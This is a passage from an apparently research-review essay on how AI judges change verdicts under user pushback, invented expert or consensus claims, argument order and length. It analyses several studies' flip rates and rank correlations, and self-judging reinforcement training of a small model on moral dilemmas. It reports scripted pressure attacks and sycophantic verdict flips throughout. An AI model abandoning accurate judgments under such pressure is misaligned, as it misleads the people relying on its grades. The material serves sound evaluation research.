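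Comparing levels 2 and 3 is more useful for the question of authority, because both draw on the same stock of prepared arguments. At level 2 the user writes "I think this response is unsafe" and gives the argument. At level 3 the user attributes that conclusion to an expert and presents the argument as the expert's analysis. Adding the expert increased the effect by 2.1 points after one message and 2.0 after ten on the two-way scale, and by 0.4 points after one message and 2.7 after ten on the five-point scale. This comparison comes close to measuring the cue effect for Professor Marsh on a judge that has already given a verdict, and the effect is small.

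The difference isn't quite a cue effect, because the expert replaces the user's own disagreement instead of adding to it. If models give weight to the user's opinion, the difference understates the expert's effect. The Meta researchers also didn't attach the same expert to the texts at the first grading, so there is no matching effect in the judge role to compare it with.

Invented consensus worked much better than a single expert, but its message contains three arguments instead of one, so it is longer and offers more reasons as well as claiming more support. Length alone can make a message more persuasive. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, one model tried to talk another out of its answer. It succeeded 46% of the time when it sent only its message and 66% when it added its written reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62%, and filling the same space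 with a repeated conclusion gave 71%.

Length had a large effect on models that already had an answer, so the judges' preference for padding seems less likely to be peculiar to grading. But the study put filler where the persuader's reasoning would go, which is different from writing a wordy paragraph, and it used exam questions and debatable claims instead of moral dilemmas.

#### Hard cases and wrong turns

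The Meta researchers mostly chose borderline texts, on which they expected judges to be unsure. They repeated one task, the two-way version of the safety dataset WildGuard, with 100 texts drawn at random. Flip rates at levels 1 to 5 fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 12% and 20%. The adaptive persuader's success rate was 70% on both samples. The table's figures for scripted pressure are therefore probably too high for everyday grading, though the check covers only one task.

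In the five of six datasets that have reference labels, between 56% and 63% of flips were corrupting at levels 1 to 5, and 70% were at level 6. The researchers conclude that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. The shares alone don't establish that, because they depend on how many of the first verdicts were right. If a judge starts with 70 right verdicts out of 100 and reverses a fifth of all its verdicts at random, it will make on average 14 corrupting flips and 6 corrective ones, which is a corrupting share of 70% without any tendency to prefer the wrong answer.

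Dutta and Moharir also challenged judges, whose initial verdicts agreed with human preferences 68% of the time. Under challenge, the judges gave up 45% of the verdicts that agreed and 54% of those that didn't, so they were somewhat more likely to drop a bad verdict than a good one. But because most verdicts were good to begin with, about 31 in every 100 flipped from good to bad and about 17 from bad to good, which made 64% of the flips harmful. Letting users argue with such a judge will therefore make its grades worse, but this doesn't mean the judge can't tell which objections are right.

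### Fragile texts and fragile judges

The Meta data can also answer a version of the main question. When texts are compared, a judge's sensitivity to the order of the arguments moderately predicts how easily people can talk it out of a verdict. Order sensitivity does not predict this when judges are compared with each other, and at first sight the more sensitive judges even seem harder to persuade.

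For each task, the researchers compared how often a text's verdicts flipped under challenge with three things they could measure beforehand. The mean absolute rank correlation was 0.59 for the size of the majority among the nine judges' first verdicts, 0.42 for the verdict's stability under repetition, and 0.37 for its stability when the opposing arguments swapped places. Because these are absolute values, pure noise would also give a positive mean, but only about 0.08 with about 100 texts per task.

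The texts on which order affects the verdict tend to be those on which an objection succeeds. This supports the claim about items, at least for grading. But disagreement among nine different models predicts the flips better, and that disagreement isn't a bias of any judge. Order and objections may change verdicts on the same texts mainly because those verdicts were close.

Several other results also suggest that judges' verdicts are easier to flip in less clear-cut cases. Invented consensus flipped 37% of the judges' two-way verdicts when WildGuard's three human annotators had split two to one, compared with 27% when all three had agreed. Dutta and Moharir's challenges flipped 75% of verdicts on pairs where their two judges had initially disagreed, and 43% where they had agreed. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary cues, with nobody objecting to the verdict, and found that each further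 0.1 of margin in a judge's own probabilities halved the odds that a cue would flip its verdict.

#### Comparing the nine judges

Comparing judges instead of texts requires a single figure per judge for each kind of fragility. *Jagged Judges* doesn't report the correlation between the two, but its averages are enough to calculate it. The table lists how often reordering the arguments changed each judge's verdict and how often the judge flipped under challenge, averaged over the 14 tasks and six levels. Rank 1 is the lowest rate in each column, and d is the difference between the two ranks.

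| Judge | Reasoning mode | Changed by order | Rank | Flipped under challenge | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | off | 1.9% | 1 | 40.9% | 6 | 25 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | off | 2.0% | 2 | 48.8% | 7 | 25 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | off | 2.7% | 3 | 48.9% | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 2.9% | 4 | 30.3% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | off | 3.3% | 5 | 57.8% | 9 | 16 |
| Grok-4.1 | off | 4.1% | 6 | 35.4% | 5 | 1 |
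| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 4.3% | 7 | 21.3% | 3 | 16 |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | on | 5.4% | 8 | 18.8% | 1 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | on | 6.4% | 9 | 20.1% | 2 | 49 |

The squared rank differences add up to 206. With nine judges, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6 × 206 / (9 × 80), or about −0.72. Shuffling the ranks would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. Taken at face value, the judges with more position bias tended to be harder to persuade. A developer who picked Claude 4.6 Opus because reordering hardly affected it would have picked a judge that gave up nearly half its verdicts when challenged.

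The positive correlation across texts and the negative one across judges can both hold. Suppose two judges each grade 100 texts, of which 20 are borderline. Reordering changes 2 of the first judge's verdicts and 5 of the second's, all on borderline texts. Under challenge, the first judge changes 16 borderline verdicts and 30 clear ones, and the second changes 10 borderline verdicts and 5 clear ones. Both judges change a larger share of their borderline verdicts than of their clear ones in both tests. But the second judge, which is more sensitive to order, changes only 15 verdicts in total under challenge, compared with 46 for the first.

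#### Reasoning mode as a confound

The correlation of −0.72 doesn't show that position bias makes a judge harder to persuade, because the nine judges didn't run under the same conditions. Each model ran at its default setting, so three reasoned before answering and six didn't. Those three, at the bottom of the table, have the highest rates of change under reordering and the lowest flip rates under challenge. Two groups separated like this produce a strong negative correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group.

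Among the six judges without reasoning, the new ranks for order are 1 to 6 from the top of the table down, and the new ranks for flips are 3, 4, 5, 1, 6 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 4, 4, 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 38. The coefficient is 1 − 6 × 38 / (6 × 35), or about −0.09, so the pattern that made position bias look protective no longer appears. Six judges are too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction, particularly as the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus are practically tied.

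The two versions of Grok-4.1 are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. The version that reasons changed its verdict slightly more often under reordering (5.4% against 4.1%) and about half as often when challenged (18.8% against 35.4%). If reasoning generally has both effects, it would produce the −0.72 by itself. The Gemini models can't help settle this, since both ran with reasoning on and any difference could just as well come from how Google trains them.

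The effect isn't specific to order either. Replacing the order column with the rate of change under exact repetition gives a rank correlation of −0.73, almost the same as before. Over ten identical runs, Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 11.7% of texts, and the ordinary Grok-4.1 on 3.1%. A model that writes out its reasoning can reason slightly differently each time, so its verdicts may vary more for reasons unrelated to bias. Some of the changes listed in the table as responses to order could be the same run-to-run variation.

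Independent evidence supports the other half of the explanation, that reasoning makes models harder to persuade. *Reasoning or Rambling?* tested the same models with thinking mode on and off, while other models tried to argue them out of correct answers to exam questions. Thinking reduced the share persuaded by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its message, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning.

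Reasoning protects models only partly, and it may not protect them on moral questions. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) put reasoning models through eight rounds of pressure and still found that they often changed their answers. The researchers classed half of these changes as self-doubt or social conformity. On Kim and Flanigan's moral questions, reasoning before answering made models more likely to follow a misleading endorsement.

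#### A correlation that changes sign

In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, the models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be more likely to give up an earlier decision, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The relationship was the opposite in the Meta data, where the rank correlation was −0.72.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. The legal study included both weak and strong models, so differences in general ability may explain its correlation. The Meta researchers tested only strong models, none of which changed more than 6.4% of its verdicts under reordering. With so little variation in ability, the reasoning setting could have been the main influence. A correlation whose sign depends on which models are sampled cannot reliably predict how a new model will behave.

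Even a judge's own flip rate on one task is a poor guide to its flip rate on another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 71% of its two-way verdicts on toxicity but only 13% on hedging, while GPT-5.2 kept 77% on toxicity and 89% on hedging. The Meta researchers found that the kinds of pressure that work on a model stay fairly similar across datasets, but its overall flip rate and its rank among the nine judges do not. A model's resistance when defending a toxicity grade is therefore unlikely to be a good guide to how it would defend its view of the pharmacist.

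Position bias is also only a proxy here for the biases that matter in an argument, and a judge with more of one bias doesn't necessarily have more of another. Neither the 0.37 across texts nor the −0.72 across judges measures whether a judge that rewards length, authority or confident wording is also persuaded by them after its verdict.

### Did the challenger win, or did the judge just move?

The prepared arguments in *Jagged Judges* always opposed the judge's first verdict, so every flip counted as a win for the challenger. Dutta and Moharir show how misleading that count can be. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Both judges seemed very stable, since repeating the exact prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts (1%) and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

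The judges then received challenges that expressed doubt, said that outside experts disagreed, or gave reasons for preferring one of the answers. When the challenge always favoured the answer that the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts flipped, and 74% flipped when it cited experts. This suggests that these judges defer to experts.

Dutta and Moharir then ran a counterbalanced version, in which they chose the answer each challenge would support without regard to the judge's verdict. The flip rate fell to 19.4% overall and to 31.7% with experts. Some of this fall was unavoidable, because about half of the challenges now supported the verdict the judge had already given. The share of verdicts on the challenger's side is more informative, and it was 51.3% after the neutral request and 49.4% after the challenge. Dutta and Moharir give the difference as −0.018, so the challenges moved the verdicts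 slightly away from the answer they supported.

These figures reveal where the flips went. Let a be the percentage of all verdicts that flipped towards the favoured answer and b the percentage that flipped away from it:

a + b = 19.4 (all flips)

a − b = −1.8 (net movement)

Adding the two equations gives 2a = 17.6, so a is 8.8 and b is 10.6. The challenge opposed about 48.7% of verdicts, and only these could flip towards the favoured answer. Of these, 18% (8.8 / 48.7) flipped. Of the 51.3% that the challenge supported, 21% (10.6 / 51.3) flipped anyway. The table compares these results with those of two imaginary judges.

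| Judge | Flips when opposed | Flips when supported | All flips | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: gives way only to opposition | 49% | 0% | 24% | +24 points |
| Imaginary: unsettled by any challenge | 19% | 19% | 19% | about 0 |
| Observed, counterbalanced | 18% | 21% | 19.4% | −1.8 points |

The first two judges have similar overall flip rates and differ only in net movement. The real judges look like the second one. They were about as likely to abandon a verdict when the user agreed with it as when the user objected. The comparison used about 600 challenges. If these were independent, the margin of error on the net movement would be roughly 3.5 points either way. A weak pull towards the favoured answer is possible, but a 24-point pull is not.

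The wording of the messages may explain why a judge drops a verdict that the user has just endorsed. The appeals to authority mention experts who disagree. When such a message favours the answer the judge has already chosen, it partly contradicts itself, and a judge that focuses mainly on the disagreement will switch to the other side. This is a guess, but it would explain why appeals to experts caused the most flips in both versions.

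Opposed verdicts flipped 49% of the time in the first version and only 18% in the second. Counterbalancing doesn't fully explain this gap, because it changes how many verdicts are opposed but shouldn't change how a judge responds to opposition, so something else must have differed. The judges' initial agreement with human preferences was also 67% in one version and 63.7% in the other, so the underlying verdicts weren't identical. Until the reason for the gap is found, neither flip rate is a reliable estimate of how often these judges change their verdicts when challenged.

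The flips don't always last, either. In another counterbalanced test, the judges were challenged with doubt, then with appeals to experts, then with reasons, all in the same conversation. The share of verdicts that differed from the first ones was 10% after the doubt, 39% after the experts and 19% after the reasons, so many of the changed verdicts must have changed back. If the test had ended after the experts, it would have shown about twice as much change.

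Both judges were from the GPT-4o family, which is now old, and they compared chatbot answers. But the same check applies to moral verdicts, where it may matter more than for most other verdicts because many are close calls that any challenge could unsettle.

### Referees who face a rebuttal

*When AI reviews science* (2026) measured the effects of the cues more directly, testing how two judges responded to prestige and confident wording before challenging the same judges' verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 machine-learning conference submissions, ranging from rejected papers to those chosen for talks, and score them from 0 to 10. In separate tests, they told the judges that a paper came from a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution, or rewrote its main claims in bolder or more cautious language. In the last test, they answered the judges' criticisms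 with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. The table gives the average change in score.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| World-leading lab | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Bolder claims | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| More cautious claims | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Confident rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

Neither referee rewarded bold claims in a paper, but both raised their scores after a confident rebuttal. Wang and colleagues give the share of papers that gained as 81% in their main text and 89% in a caption, and no score fell. They didn't compare the confident rebuttal with a hesitant one, so the tone may have contributed nothing, and the experiment can't show that confidence works on a judge only after it has given a verdict.

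The rebuttal also always argued for a higher score, so a referee that raises its score whenever it is asked to look again would give the same result. A counterbalanced version, in which some messages argue that the score was too high, would detect this. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttal rounds and suggests sycophancy as a possible reason, which at least makes it unlikely that referees revise their scores mainly because the rebuttals are right.

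Gemini showed larger biases than GPT 5.1 on tone and prestige, but GPT 5.1 gave more ground to the rebuttal. Gemini scored bold papers 0.42 points higher than cautious ones, while GPT 5.1's scores for the two differed by only 0.02. The gap between the famous lab and the obscure one was 1.06 points for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT 5.1. An editor who chose GPT 5.1 for its smaller biases would therefore have picked the referee that was easier to persuade. With only two models, though, chance alone would produce a mismatch like this half the time.

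## Whether a grader's score for an argument predicts its effect

A developer who wants to know which arguments will change a model's verdicts could ask a grader to score the arguments instead of studying cues. If the argument about near misses scores 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness, one might expect it to change more verdicts about the pharmacist than an argument that scores 3. Three studies have compared arguments' scores with their effects, and the results seem at first to disagree.

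### Better reasoning wins more often

Kim and Khashabi found a clear link between a grader's score for a rebuttal and whether it succeeded. They sampled 319 of their full rebuttals and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not among the eight models they challenged, score both the original reasoning and the rebuttal. The rubric gives 1 to 5 points each for clarity, plausible premises, logic, evidence and depth, so totals run from 5 to 25. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.89 points higher than the original reasoning, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.58 points lower.

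The 3.5-point gap between those averages is very unlikely to be due to chance. But scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the two groups overlap heavily. The figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.25 between a rebuttal's relative score and its success. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, rebuttals that outscored the original succeeded about 69% of the time, and those that scored lower succeeded about 49%.

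Part of the link may come from correctness. The rubric covers whether the premises are true and the evidence accurate, so a grader that can identify the right answer will mark down reasoning that leads to a wrong one. The challenged models also accepted right rebuttals more often than wrong ones, so right rebuttals make up about 60% of the successes but 38% of the failures. If a right rebuttal scored 4 points above the original on average and a wrong one 4 points below, the difference in correctness alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 points, half of what Kim and Khashabi found. The pharmacist's case has no established answer, so correctness could not link scores and success there.

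Differences between the challenged models may explain some of the rest. Weaker models tend to write worse reasoning and face stronger opponents, so rebuttals to them get higher relative scores. Some weak models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, also give in more often regardless of the argument. The scores would then partly predict which models give in rather than which arguments are more persuasive.

Length is another possible explanation. Kim and Khashabi ran this analysis because they suspected that fuller rebuttals might win on length alone, but they don't report adjusting for it. A grader with verbosity bias might give a longer rebuttal more points for depth. If longer rebuttals also persuade the target more often, scores and success will rise together even when the reasoning is no better.

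### Ratings of moral arguments

In a study of moral dilemmas, Wang and Koch used ratings to test whether arguments for positions far from the target's own failed merely because they were worse arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated all 546 arguments from 1 to 7 for persuasiveness, clarity and how well they fitted the position they defended. It was not told how far that position was from the target's. Wang and Koch then estimated how much each further step between the two positions changed the shift towards the recommended answer. Adding the ratings, length and emotional tone to the calculation changed this estimate by only 3% to 19%.

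It would be easy to conclude that the ratings don't matter, but the stability of the distance coefficient doesn't show that. With a single rating, the relationship is:

Coefficient for distance alone = coefficient for distance adjusted for the rating + (effect of the rating × change in the rating per place of distance)

If near and distant arguments get equally good ratings, the last term is zero, and the distance coefficient stays the same however strongly the ratings predict persuasion. The same applies to length, so this analysis isn't evidence that targets lack verbosity bias. The coefficients for the ratings and for length would show directly whether either predicts persuasion, but Wang and Koch don't report them.

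They report that distance alone explains 1% to 14% of the variation in the models' shifts, depending on the model, and that the additional measures raise this by 2 to 6 percentage points. Even if the persuasiveness rating accounted for the whole increase, its correlation with the shift at a given distance would be only about 0.15 to 0.26. Some of the increase is probably noise, because adding five or six meaningless measures to about 250 trials would raise the explained variation by around 2 percentage points on average.

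Sonnet's ratings also seem to depend more on what an argument recommends than on how it is written. For 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch had GPT-4o write five new versions of each argument. About 83% of the variation in rated persuasiveness was between combinations of dilemma and position, and 17% was between versions of the same argument. Perhaps GPT-4o wrote much the same thing five times, or some positions are easier to defend. GPT-4o may also have argued more persuasively for positions it believes, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models do this in debates on subjective questions. Or Sonnet may give higher ratings to positions it agrees with.

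### More rhetoric, same effect

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found no link between an argument's score and its effect, but the score rated rhetoric rather than quality. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with a supporting explanation, and asked them to judge whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the 14 judges, wrote the answers and the explanations. It also rewrote its step-by-step explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, compliments and expert endorsements, and was instructed to keep the evidence and write 80 to 100 words.

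Three models then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how much it pushed the reader by means other than describing the evidence. They agreed closely on which techniques were the most rhetorical. But across the 41 techniques, the correlation between a technique's average rating and the fall in rejections of wrong answers was 0.00. For each rater's scores alone, the correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04.

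Two of the three raters, Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5.4 mini, were also among the 14 judges. But Cai and colleagues compared the ratings only with the average effect on all the judges, so the result doesn't show whether a model's ratings can predict changes in its own verdicts.

Judges rejected 42% of wrong answers that had no explanation and about 30% of those with one, whether it was plain or persuasive. When the explanation was a vague text that would fit almost any image, they rejected 46%. The judges seem to have responded to text that supported the particular answer, and the added rhetoric made no difference on average.

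Adding an appeal to authority to an explanation that already supported the answer gave no measurable advantage, although expert labels have large effects on some graders. The original step-by-step explanations reduced rejections by 14 percentage points. Expert endorsement reduced them by 12 to 14 points, depending on whether the writer could see the image, and endorsement by an authority reduced them by 11 to 12.

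The correlation of zero is imprecise because it comes from 41 techniques, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.3. The techniques' average effects also differed little, ranging from about 9 to 15 points, and different techniques worked best on different judges. Even a good predictor of a technique's average effect would therefore poorly predict its effect on a particular judge.

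### Why the three results are compatible

The results look less contradictory when expressed as correlations. The first two figures in this table are calculated from the published results, and the third is based on averages for whole techniques instead of individual arguments.

| Study | What the grader rated | Whose verdicts | Correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Khashabi | Quality of reasoning, including whether it is true | Eight challenged models, not including the grader | About 0.25 |
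| Wang and Koch | Persuasiveness, clarity and fit | Eight challenged models, including the grader | At most 0.15 to 0.26, even if one rating explains the whole increase |
| Cai and colleagues | Amount of rhetoric | Average of 14 judges, including two of the three raters | 0.00 |

The arguments in the two studies also varied in different ways. Kim and Khashabi's grader compared separate pieces of reasoning, some sound and some badly flawed. Cai and colleagues tried to keep the evidence the same and vary only its presentation. A score for quality can therefore predict success while a score for rhetoric does not. An argument for reporting the pharmacist's colleague would lose points for quality if it contradicted itself and gain points for rhetoric if it added a threat.

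Cues such as length, authority and confident wording leave an argument's reasons unchanged, so the study of rhetoric is more relevant to their effects. If a grader's scores predict an argument's success because the grader recognises good reasons, that doesn't show that these cues affect the grader and the target in the same way.

The choice of arguments can also hide a grader's failures. Kim and Khashabi's grader scored only full rebuttals, but the bare message "The answer should be C" succeeded far more often than those rebuttals. That message would presumably have scored close to the minimum, so including such messages could have weakened or even reversed the correlation.

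Asking a grader for a forecast instead of a score might help. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a model reads a person's post and a reply, then judges whether the reply would change the person's view. It does this once as an observer and once while playing the person who wrote the post. Even when playing that person, the model is not in the target role, because the view isn't its own.

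### Judges that mark down what they disagree with

A developer could avoid the mismatch between grader and target by having the target rate the arguments itself, but a model's own beliefs can distort its ratings. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this distortion in all 15 models it tested. Its dataset contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, some of them matters of opinion and others misinformation or harmful. The models rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Bare claims that agreed with what a model learned in training could score 6 or 7, while well-crafted arguments for the opposite view scored 1 or 2.

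In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" scored 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, because neither contains an argument. On average, negating a harmful one-sentence claim raised its score by 0.8 points for Qwen3 4B, 1.6 for GPT-4o mini and 2.6 for Aya Expanse 8B.

Telling the models to judge rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed did not remove the bias. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model wrote that the claim lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. The bias also appeared when models graded essays. GPT-4o mini scored well-written essays 2.8 points lower when their conclusions were harmful, though for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was only 0.2 points.

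These ratings could be justified if true claims are more persuasive. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. In extreme cases, its score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. The average changes were a rise of about 1.2 points and a fall of about 1.1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect.

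Zahraei and colleagues argue that this rules out truth-tracking, because there is no truth about a fictional person. The experiment shows that acquiring a belief changes the ratings. But a model trained on a thousand documents praising Anvik may treat them as evidence that Anvik is honest, as a human reader might. Its ratings could still follow the rule that true claims are persuasive, even though it has wrongly learned that the claims about Anvik are true.

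### Can a model's ratings forecast its own resistance?

Suppose a model has said that the pharmacist should keep quiet, and a researcher asks it to rate the argument for reporting. If it behaves like the models in Zahraei and colleagues' study, it will rate the argument low partly because it disagrees. The low rating might still correctly predict that the model won't change its verdict, since a firmly held view could cause both. But the rating would then measure how firmly the model holds its view, not how good the argument is.

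Such ratings could predict which dilemmas have easily flipped verdicts without predicting which argument works better on a given dilemma. Suppose a model rates two arguments about the pharmacist 2 and 3, and they flip its verdict 10% and 5% of the time. It rates two arguments about a more evenly balanced dilemma 5 and 6, and they flip its verdict 40% and 35% of the time. Across all four arguments, the correlation between rating and flip rate is 0.88, but within each dilemma the higher-rated argument flips the verdict less often.

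A model that scores a claim low because it disagrees may still accept the claim when a user asserts it. In Zahraei and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini scored harmful claims lower than their negations. But when Kim and Khashabi told it "The answer should be" followed by a wrong option, it gave up 61% of its correct answers. The two studies used different questions, and the model's exam answers may be easier to change than its rejection of harmful claims.

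Wang and Koch's data contain a hint about moral verdicts, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated the arguments and was one of the models they targeted. If Sonnet gave lower ratings to arguments far from its own view, and those ratings predicted its resistance, adjusting for the ratings should have weakened the effect of distance. Instead, the effect became about 10% stronger. So at least one of those assumptions may be wrong for Sonnet, but the change is small and the calculation also included clarity, fit, length and tone.

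To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to rate several arguments against its own moral verdict, then present each argument in a separate conversation that branches off after that verdict. If they also said that Professor Marsh endorsed half of the arguments, they could see whether her endorsement raises the model's ratings and how often it changes its verdict by similar amounts, or raises only the ratings.

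## Explanations for overlap and divergence

If Professor Marsh's endorsement raised both a model's rating of an argument and the number of verdicts the argument changed, the model might favour endorsements in either role. If it raised only the rating, the cause would have to be some difference between grading and arguing. Four explanations cover most of the results so far. They are compatible, and different ones may be true of different models.

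*One taste* means that a model learned in training to favour certain surface features, such as references or firm wording, and favours them both when judging and when being persuaded. *Weak conviction* means that it has no firm view on some questions, so any kind of pressure can change its answer to them. *Deference* means that it gives way to whoever is speaking to it, which can happen only in a conversation. *Attachment* means that it keeps an answer because it believes the answer is its own, whether or not it is.

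| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One taste | A cue that earns an argument higher marks also helps it change verdicts. The models with the largest cue effects as judges also have the largest as targets. | A cue helps an argument in one role and does nothing, or hurts it, in the other. |
| Weak conviction | The same dilemmas give way to reordering, citations and plain objections. | A model gives up firm verdicts as often as close ones. |
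| Deference | An argument wins more often when a user sends it than when the model reads it as a judge. | A view has the same influence whoever holds it. |
| Attachment | A model changes an answer less often when it believes the answer is its own. | A model gives up its own answers as readily as anyone else's. |

### A model that judges its own arguments

Most studies test a finished model, but in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on its own judgments and measured what changed in each role. The three Google DeepMind researchers used Gemma-4 4B, a small model, and 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. In each dilemma, a person can fulfil either of two duties but not both, which the researchers checked with a logic solver. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical frameworks in turn, including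 utilitarianism and care ethics.

For each dilemma and framework, the model writes eight arguments. It then compares all 28 possible pairs in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. The judging prompt lists fifteen qualities to consider, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, and includes an instruction not to be influenced by length. An argument wins a pair if the model picks it in both orders. If the pick changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.

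A formula then converts the wins and ties into a strength, s, for each argument:

P(argument i beats argument j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν e^(s_j))

The number ν is greater than 1, which leaves room for ties. If ν were 2 and the two arguments were equally strong, each would win a third of the time and they would tie a third of the time. The reward is the strength minus a penalty for length:

Reward = strength − 0.30 × (length − average length of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight lengths)

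Finally, the training compares each argument's reward with the average of the other seven. It makes the model more likely to write arguments above this average and less likely to write those below it. For example, an argument with a strength of 0.9 that is one standard deviation longer than average gets a reward of 0.6. If the other seven average 0.1, it is ahead by 0.5. Because the arguer and the judge share the same weights, each step also changes the judge, though nothing rewards it for judging well.

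#### A taste for "must"

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked 101 features of the model's output. Among the stylistic features, "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with higher reward, which rose by 0.12 for each additional standard deviation in their use. The model's use of these words increased by about one standard deviation between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, but by only 0.26 after adjusting for its longer answers. It used "because" and "even if" less often, so it weighed reasons less and prescribed more. Across all the stylistic features, the reward for a feature and the change in its use had a correlation of 0.61.

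The judge's preferences clearly shaped the model's writing. But reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns a reward, even if the reward comes from a different model, so the correlation is weak evidence that the same preferences govern everything the model does. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't train a version of the model against a separate, fixed judge, which would have shown whether judging itself made a difference. A model that writes "must" more often also isn't necessarily more easily persuaded by it. To test that, they would have had to challenge the model's verdicts with firm and mild versions of the same argument.

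The judge's preferences also depended on who wrote the arguments. With human-written arguments, its overall preference agreed most often with its judgment of which argument had better rhetoric. With its own arguments, its overall preference correlated strongly (0.94) with how reasonable the argument was and how well it met likely objections, and least with rhetoric (0.53). If a model's preferences vary this much when it judges, there is little reason to expect them to stay the same when it is being persuaded.

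Verbosity bias remains untested here because the reward penalised length. Without the penalty, the judge would have favoured the longer arguments among the eight. The penalty removed that preference, but the average argument still grew from 780 words to 1,078. This is possible because the penalty compares each argument only with the other seven, so if all eight grow by 300 words, none loses reward.

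#### Steadier verdicts, less steady judgments

The researchers then compared the model before and after training on tasks it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous moral dilemmas that change with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Comparisons of human-written arguments that change with the order of the arguments | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Replies to requests for advice that accept the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
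| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |

In the first two rows, training more than halved the effect of order on the model's own moral verdicts but increased it when the same weights judged other people's arguments. (The 29.9% is the 33.5% of pairs that the judge left unresolved before training, minus the 3.6% that it explicitly called ties.) A developer who monitored only the judge would have concluded that the model was becoming less stable, even though its own verdicts were becoming more stable.

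This is good evidence that stability in one role need not carry over to the other, though it comes from a single small model and the two tests use different material. The judge's preferences seem to have changed little. On the pairs where it gave a consistent preference both before and after training, it agreed with human raters 82% of the time in both cases.

The last two rows measure whether the model yields to a user. A reply accepts the user's framing if it adopts the user's way of presenting the problem. A model shows moral sycophancy if it sides with whichever party to a conflict tells the story. Steadier verdicts didn't make the model resist users more on either measure. With the larger Gemma-4 31B as grader, acceptance of framing also rose after training, but from 54.3% to 58.6%. The graders' figures are so far apart that only the direction of the change means much.

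De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest available premise, the one in the user's message. They haven't tested this, but it fits one result obtained without any training. Putting four randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt cut order-dependent moral verdicts from 14.3% to 4.3% and raised acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 81.4%. Neither measure involves arguing with a model after it has given a verdict, so the study tests the model as a target of persuasion only indirectly.

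### Close calls

Weak conviction best explains why verdicts on the same items tend to change under different tests. In *Jagged Judges*, for example, the size of the majority among nine judges predicted flips better than any one judge's sensitivity to order did. Similarly, before training, reordering the options changed 14.3% of Gemma's verdicts on ambiguous moral dilemmas but only 1.2% on clear ones.

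Difficult comparisons explain only some of the instability. When Gemma-4 31B compared human-written arguments, the order of presentation changed its preference in 16.6% of pairs that people found nearly equal and 2.6% of pairs where people strongly preferred one argument. For the 4B model, the figures were 35.1% and 22.7%. Most of the 4B model's order-dependence remained even when one argument was clearly better, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute to limited capacity rather than difficult comparisons.

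Wang and Koch test this more directly on moral dilemmas. In their second study, they added to the prompt an answer the model had not chosen, and measured whether the model adopted it. If weak conviction makes a model easier to sway, the model should adopt the added answer less often when it gave its original choice a high probability. Six of the seven models for which they could estimate the effect showed this tendency, and it was statistically significant in four. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency, but not significantly.

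The pattern is less clear when persuasion is measured by how much probability shifted to the planted answer. By this measure, greater confidence significantly reduced the shift in two models and significantly increased it in GPT-4o. Probability may be a poor measure of conviction in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its first choice an average probability of 98%, and Qwen 3.7 Max was almost completely certain every time, so the probabilities may not show which dilemmas these models are easy to persuade on.

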